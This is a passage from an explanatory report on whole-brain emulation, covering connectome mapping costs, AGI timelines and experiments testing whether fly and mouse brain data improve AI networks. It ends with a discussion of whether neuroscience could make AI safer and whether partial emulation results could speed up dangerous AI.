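A crude calculation of mapping costs shows how much the date of a human emulation depends on AI. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in the 39 years after the first worm connectome appeared, so it halved about every 5.3 years. At that rate, the cost of a human connectome would fall to $10 billion in the late 2070s. If AI cut today's cost to $6 per neuron and the old trend then continued, it would reach $10 billion in the mid-2050s. The calculation compares different species and leaves out everything an emulation needs besides mapping, so it supports "a few decades" only as an optimistic guess.

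A lack of people and money also slows the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A large funder could probably speed up mapping a good deal by buying microscopes, but finding a way to record deep inside a living mammal's brain would be harder to speed up with money.

### Whether advanced AI will come first

If general AI arrives long before a human emulation, the emulation can't help anyone invent it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed predictions of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies,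 expect it within one to four years. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but its answers date from 2023, and that median was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's.

These forecasts are also uncertain and use different definitions, but nearly all of them put general AI before a human emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI progress stalled for decades or emulation became much cheaper than its supporters expect. Making emulation that cheap would depend on better AI, at least for tracing neurons. That AI might not have to be general, since PATHFINDER does only one job, but the imaging would still be expensive.

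The argument is much weaker against work on small animals. A fly or zebrafish emulation completed between 2029 and 2034 could arrive before general AI or at about the same time. If it revealed a more efficient way to learn, AI developers might still use that method. They could also use partial results, such as a connectome combined with recordings, before an emulation is complete.

Advanced AI might also make a human emulation possible. It could take over the remaining correction work, write faster simulation software and learn to predict how neurons behave from their structure. Jain and Lichtman report early successes in using AI to infer cell types and some molecular features directly from electron microscope images. If general AI arrives in the 2030s, human emulation could come earlier than in forecasts that assume ordinary scientific progress.

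Even a very capable AI would need physical data, so someone would have to build the microscopes, prepare the tissue and image it. Because mapping destroys the brain, a team that failed to record an important molecule would have to start again with another brain. The team would presumably want to succeed with a mouse first, and checking that an emulated mouse learns normally over several months would require watching real mice for just as long. AI might find much cheaper ways to do some of this, though nobody can say how much cheaper. An emulation that depended on general AI would come too late to help create it, so it would have to be built for other reasons, such as testing treatments for brain diseases.

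## Whether detailed brain data has improved AI systems

Researchers can already test whether brain data can improve AI, without a finished emulation. They build a fly's wiring or a mouse's brain activity into an artificial network and compare it with an ordinary one. In most tests so far, the brain data made little difference, helped only on a simple task, or helped because of one general idea that engineers could use without the data.

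AI developers could copy the layout of the brain's circuits or the rules by which its connections change, train models on recordings of its activity, or borrow ideas for hardware. Circuit layout is the easiest to test, because anyone can download a published connectome.

### A search method from the fly's sense of smell

In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha adapted the fly's smell circuit into a method for finding similar items in a large collection, such as images that look alike. Programs often do this by giving each item a short code, called a hash, so that similar items get similar codes. Comparing codes is much faster than comparing the items.

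In the fly, smell signals arrive through about 50 channels and spread to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from only a handful of channels. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the few percent of Kenyon cells with the strongest input. The search method does the same with an item x, written as a list of numbers. It calculates

y = Mᵀx

where M is a table of ones and zeros showing which inputs reach which cells. The item's code is the list of the k cells with the largest values in y. The standard method multiplies x by k sets of random numbers and keeps the k results.

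In *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, Senge (2026) repeated the experiment and found a limited gain. With k at 4, the fly method scored 3.1 times as high as the standard one at finding similar handwritten digits. Its lead shrank as the codes grew longer, and on smell data the standard method overtook it once k reached about 8 to 16.

The fly method also does far more arithmetic than the standard method. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the larger version of the fly method uses 7,840 cells that each add up about 78 pixels, which takes roughly 615,000 additions. The standard method with k = 4 takes 6,272 operations. When Senge allowed both methods the same amount of arithmetic, the standard one did better on every dataset. The fly method might still suit hardware on which active units use more resources than arithmetic, but Senge didn't test this.

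Nobody had fully mapped the circuit in 2017, so the method's inventors filled the table M at random. Senge replaced the random table with the measured wiring of four flies and compared it with rewired copies that kept the same number of connections for every channel and every cell. The real wiring scored a median of 1.6% lower than the copies. Changing the fly's wiring so that every channel reached the same number of cells raised the average score by 3.9% to 6.4%. The method's success therefore came from spreading a signal over many cells and keeping only the strongest responses. This required some knowledge of the fly's anatomy, but no connectome or emulation.

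Control networks inspired by the worm don't copy its connectome either. In 2020 Mathias Lechner and colleagues trained a network with only 19 control neurons to keep a car in its lane, using an ordinary image-processing network to supply its input. They borrowed the worm's general arrangement of neurons in layers from sensing to movement, and a simple model of how its neurons respond. But they drew the individual connections at random within rules for each layer.

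### Real wiring against rewired copies

Other researchers have used whole connectomes as the layout of artificial networks. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) reports the largest gain. The researchers took the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 25.6 million connections between neurons, and trained the strength of each connection. One version learned to add whole numbers with totals up to 100. Another learned to describe simulated sensations on a fly's legs, in the right order, with a vocabulary of 100 words.

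They trained rewired copies in the same way. Each neuron in a copy kept its original number of incoming and outgoing connections, but fewer than 1% of the original connections remained.

| Test | Real wiring | Rewired copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pairs of numbers not used in training | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Language, averaged over four ways of connecting inputs and outputs | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Language, one way of connecting them, 20 rewired copies | 71.4% | 46.6% on average, 58.9% at best |

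Guessing would score 16.7% on the language test. The gaps are large, and in the last comparison the real wiring beat all 20 copies. But the tasks are tiny by the standards of current AI, and the team didn't compare the fly network with a strong conventional system. The one conventional network they tested had about as many trained weights as the fly network and scored 8.7% on the language test. That is worse than guessing, which suggests the training setup suited it badly.

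The network is also far from an emulation. It ignores whether each real connection excites or inhibits, and uses synapse counts only to decide which neurons connect. Its advantage may come from a fairly simple property of the wiring, the large share of two-way connections. About 30% of the real connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the rewired copies. Cho and colleagues suggest testing rewired copies that keep this property. If those did as well as the real wiring, engineers could build random networks with many two-way connections instead of using the fly's map.

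Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found no such advantage in the motion-vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues. When the real wiring and a random network started from the same untrained settings, the random network's error was 0.002 lower. A rewired network that preserved each neuron's number of connections also did about as well as the real one. The real wiring had seemed much better in an initial comparison, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for the random network, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the real wiring.

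This is a useful warning about unfair comparisons, but Dhiman stopped training after 5 or 10 steps, so it is weak evidence about how well the networks would eventually perform. The stricter rewiring also left at least two-thirds of the original connections in place, because it made 250,000 swaps among about 1.5 million connections and each swap changes two. The incomplete rewiring doesn't affect the comparison with the random network.

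Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, found that some rewired networks did better than the fly's own wiring. They connected a fly connectome to a model of the fly's eye and trained the combined model to tell circles from stars. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 70% for networks whose connections could go anywhere in the brain. Free rewiring creates many long connections, which let signals reach nearly every neuron within two steps. This probably helped a great deal, because the models had only three steps to answer.

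Long connections take a lot of resources for an animal to build and run, so the team also deleted connections at random until the total wiring length matched the fly's. These networks still performed better than the real one. The fly's wiring outperformed only networks that also kept its mix of short and long connections. The claim in the paper's abstract that the biological network does better "at matched wiring cost" is therefore too strong. The fly's advantage over those networks may interest chip designers, who also have to limit long wires, more than people who write software. The choice of comparison network can decide the result, as Park also found with evolved virtual flies.

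Studies of human connectomes have a similar problem. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, used maps of the links between 83 or 90 brain regions as "reservoirs", networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the final step that reads out an answer. Earlier studies had found that human connectomes make better reservoirs than rewired copies. But rewiring changes both which regions connect and which connections are strong, so Bertamini and colleagues separated the two effects.

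Let s be the real network's score and s̄ the average score of the same wiring after its connection strengths have been reassigned by the rule used for the rewired copies. Let μ be the copies' average score and σ their standard deviation. Then

(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ

The first term on the right is the effect of the wiring, and the second is the effect of where the strong connections are. In 200 adult brains, the total advantage was 0.98 standard deviations, of which wiring accounted for 0.70. With two other common ways of making the copies, wiring accounted for less than half of the advantage.

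Wiring had a clearer effect in 524 newborns, whose connectomes outperformed rewired copies by 2.28 standard deviations. However, Bertamini and colleagues also tested an artificial "small-world" network, in which most connections are local and a few are long shortcuts. They matched it to the newborn connectomes in size, number of connections and connection strengths, and it performed as well or better. Engineers could therefore get the advantage over rewired copies without a brain scan.

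Brain wiring may improve robustness or learning speed more than accuracy. In *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026), Cho and colleagues report that reservoirs based on fly wiring performed about as well as random ones with equally few connections, but coped better with losing neurons and with changes in their settings. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a controller based on the fly connectome needed less training to move a simulated fly than the networks it was compared with. This test favours the connectome, since fly wiring evolved to control a fly's body.

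### Brain recordings as training data

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) used data on nearly 12,000 mouse neurons from the MICrONS project to improve small recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. The researchers based the starting weights on how closely pairs of neurons had been active together, gave the units the neurons' real positions, and penalised long connections during training.

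On three simple decision tasks, the two versions with all these features averaged between 86.5% and 98.5% correct. Several versions with fewer of them stayed near chance on two of the tasks. The starting weights helped most, but shuffling them so that they no longer matched particular neurons made no significant difference. Replacing them with random draws from the same overall distribution did reduce accuracy. The networks therefore seem to have benefited from some pattern in the recordings without needing an exact copy of the mouse's circuit. Conventional networks can learn tasks of this kind, so the near-chance results suggest that the baselines were weak.

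Recordings of brain activity have also helped with image recognition. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to treat pictures as similar if neurons in a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. It classified noisy images more accurately than the same classifier without this training. The method required recordings but not an emulation of the cortex, and there is no public sign that developers of leading vision models have adopted it.

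### Learning rules and hardware

AI has mostly borrowed learning rules from the brain as loose ideas. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks, works well when the program is told which task it is doing. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias tested it on a harder problem, in which a network learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. It scored about 20%, which a network can reach by remembering only the last two digits. A method that replayed generated examples of earlier digits scored about 90%. The hippocampus also reactivates patterns from past experience, but the engineers needed only the general idea of replay.

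Hardware has produced a clearer gain. In 2023, IBM described NorthPole, a chip that puts memory beside the circuits that do the calculating, roughly as the brain does. This reduces the energy spent on moving data. On a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics processor made with comparable manufacturing technology. The chip runs ordinary artificial neural networks and does not imitate the electrical spikes of neurons, so its designers needed very little biological detail beyond the placement of memory.

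Cameras modelled on the retina are another example. They report changes in brightness as they happen instead of recording complete frames, which reduces the amount of data. But brain-like hardware has not displaced conventional chips. Zador and colleagues write that nearly all of industry's investment still goes into transformers running on graphics processors. In a 2025 survey, Shankar, Pan and colleagues list unreliable components, immature software and difficulties with scaling among the field's remaining problems.

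### Whether brain data could make AI safer

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether neuroscience could make advanced AI safer. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and cooperate, and the researchers think these abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns.

They assess eight proposals and use three standard safety goals. Robustness means that a system responds safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means that it does what people intend, even if their instructions are imperfect. Assurance means that people can check whether it is working as intended.

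| Proposal | Safety goal |
|---|---|
| Model the senses in detail and transfer their methods to AI | Robustness |
| Train models on brain activity and behaviour, and give them virtual bodies | Reproduce the human mind, including its safe properties |
| Build detailed biophysical models from connectomes and recordings | Reproduce the human mind, including its safe properties |
| Scale up models of human reasoning | Reproduce the human mind; assurance |
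| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification and robustness |
| Train AI through stages that imitate evolution | Specification |
| Work out what goals and rewards the brain learns from | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to study the inside of AI systems | Assurance |

Only the detailed biophysical models would clearly be emulations. In principle they could serve all three goals, because a faithful copy of a person would understand instructions and handle surprises as that person does. But Mineault and colleagues expect such models to be many years away and very inefficient to run. They also don't want to rely only on abstract principles, because nobody knows which details of the brain make people robust, so they recommend working at several levels of detail.

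They also acknowledge that people are an odd model for safe AI, since humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. Copying a brain would reproduce these faults, and errors in the copy might add new ones. They therefore propose copying only selected features, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. This is sensible, but it gives up emulation's main attraction, that builders wouldn't have to understand what they were copying. Builders would first have to find out which parts of the brain produce cooperation and whether those parts work without the rest.

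Human behaviour also depends on circumstances. Most people have limited power and live among others who can stop them. An emulation that ran much faster than a person, or existed in thousands of copies, would be in a very different position, so ordinary human behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act.

### Whether partial results could do harm

If parts of a brain can make AI more capable, work towards emulation could also make AI more dangerous. Nick Bostrom raised this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, and that such AI could be less safe than either an emulation or a system designed from scratch. Later critics go further and say that research aimed at human emulation is harmful by default. Their argument has five premises:

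1. Researchers will be able to copy parts of the human brain long before they can copy a whole one.
2. Some of these parts, or the methods for copying them, will make AI much more capable.
3. AI developers will obtain these results and use them.
4. The resulting systems will lack much of what makes people trustworthy.
5. Making such systems more capable increases the risk of a catastrophe.

On this view, a finished emulation might be worth having, because it would be an intelligent machine with human values. An unfinished project would add to the danger without providing that benefit. Let p be the chance that a project completes a human emulation in time to help, and B the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that its partial results speed up dangerous AI, and H the harm if they do. On these grounds alone, the project is worth doing only if

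pB > qH

If p were 2% and q were 20%, the benefit would have to be more than ten times the harm. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured either chance.

The first premise is very plausible, because some parts of the brain are much easier to record and model than others. The fourth is plausible too. Builders who lack data on some part of the brain may train a substitute for it, and checking that the substitute works is far easier than checking that it works as a human brain would. Each gap they fill this way weakens the case that the result shares human values.

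The second premise, that brain detail informs AI, has little experimental support so far. Fly wiring has improved results on small tasks, but usually in comparison with altered copies of the same wiring. The more practical successes needed only a general idea from the brain. Critics can fairly reply that researchers have copied very little of the brain yet. A connectome shows where the connections are but not the rules by which they change, and those rules may be the most valuable thing to copy. Past failures therefore can't refute the premise, because it is a forecast about future neuroscience.

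Some people who share the critics' fear of advanced AI think the argument should distinguish between kinds of brain research. They expect that understanding the cortex's general method of learning would be risky, because it could help developers build more capable systems. Mapping the circuits behind innate drives such as compassion might help researchers give AI better motives without making it much more capable. This distinction is useful, but nobody has shown that such motives would transfer to a machine.

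Human emulation would be such a large and long project that its partial results would be hard to keep secret until it had finished. Avoiding theory wouldn't remove the risk of AI developers using those results either. A team that could copy a whole brain without understanding it could also copy a piece of cortex, which an AI developer could then train for other purposes.

Another objection is that emulation research is too small to affect AI much, since AI companies have far more money and will probably reach general AI first. That would make both p and q small, weakening the hope that emulation will make AI safe as well as the fear that it will do harm. Supporters who promise useful algorithms from partial brain models cannot dismiss the danger as easily, because they accept the second premise.
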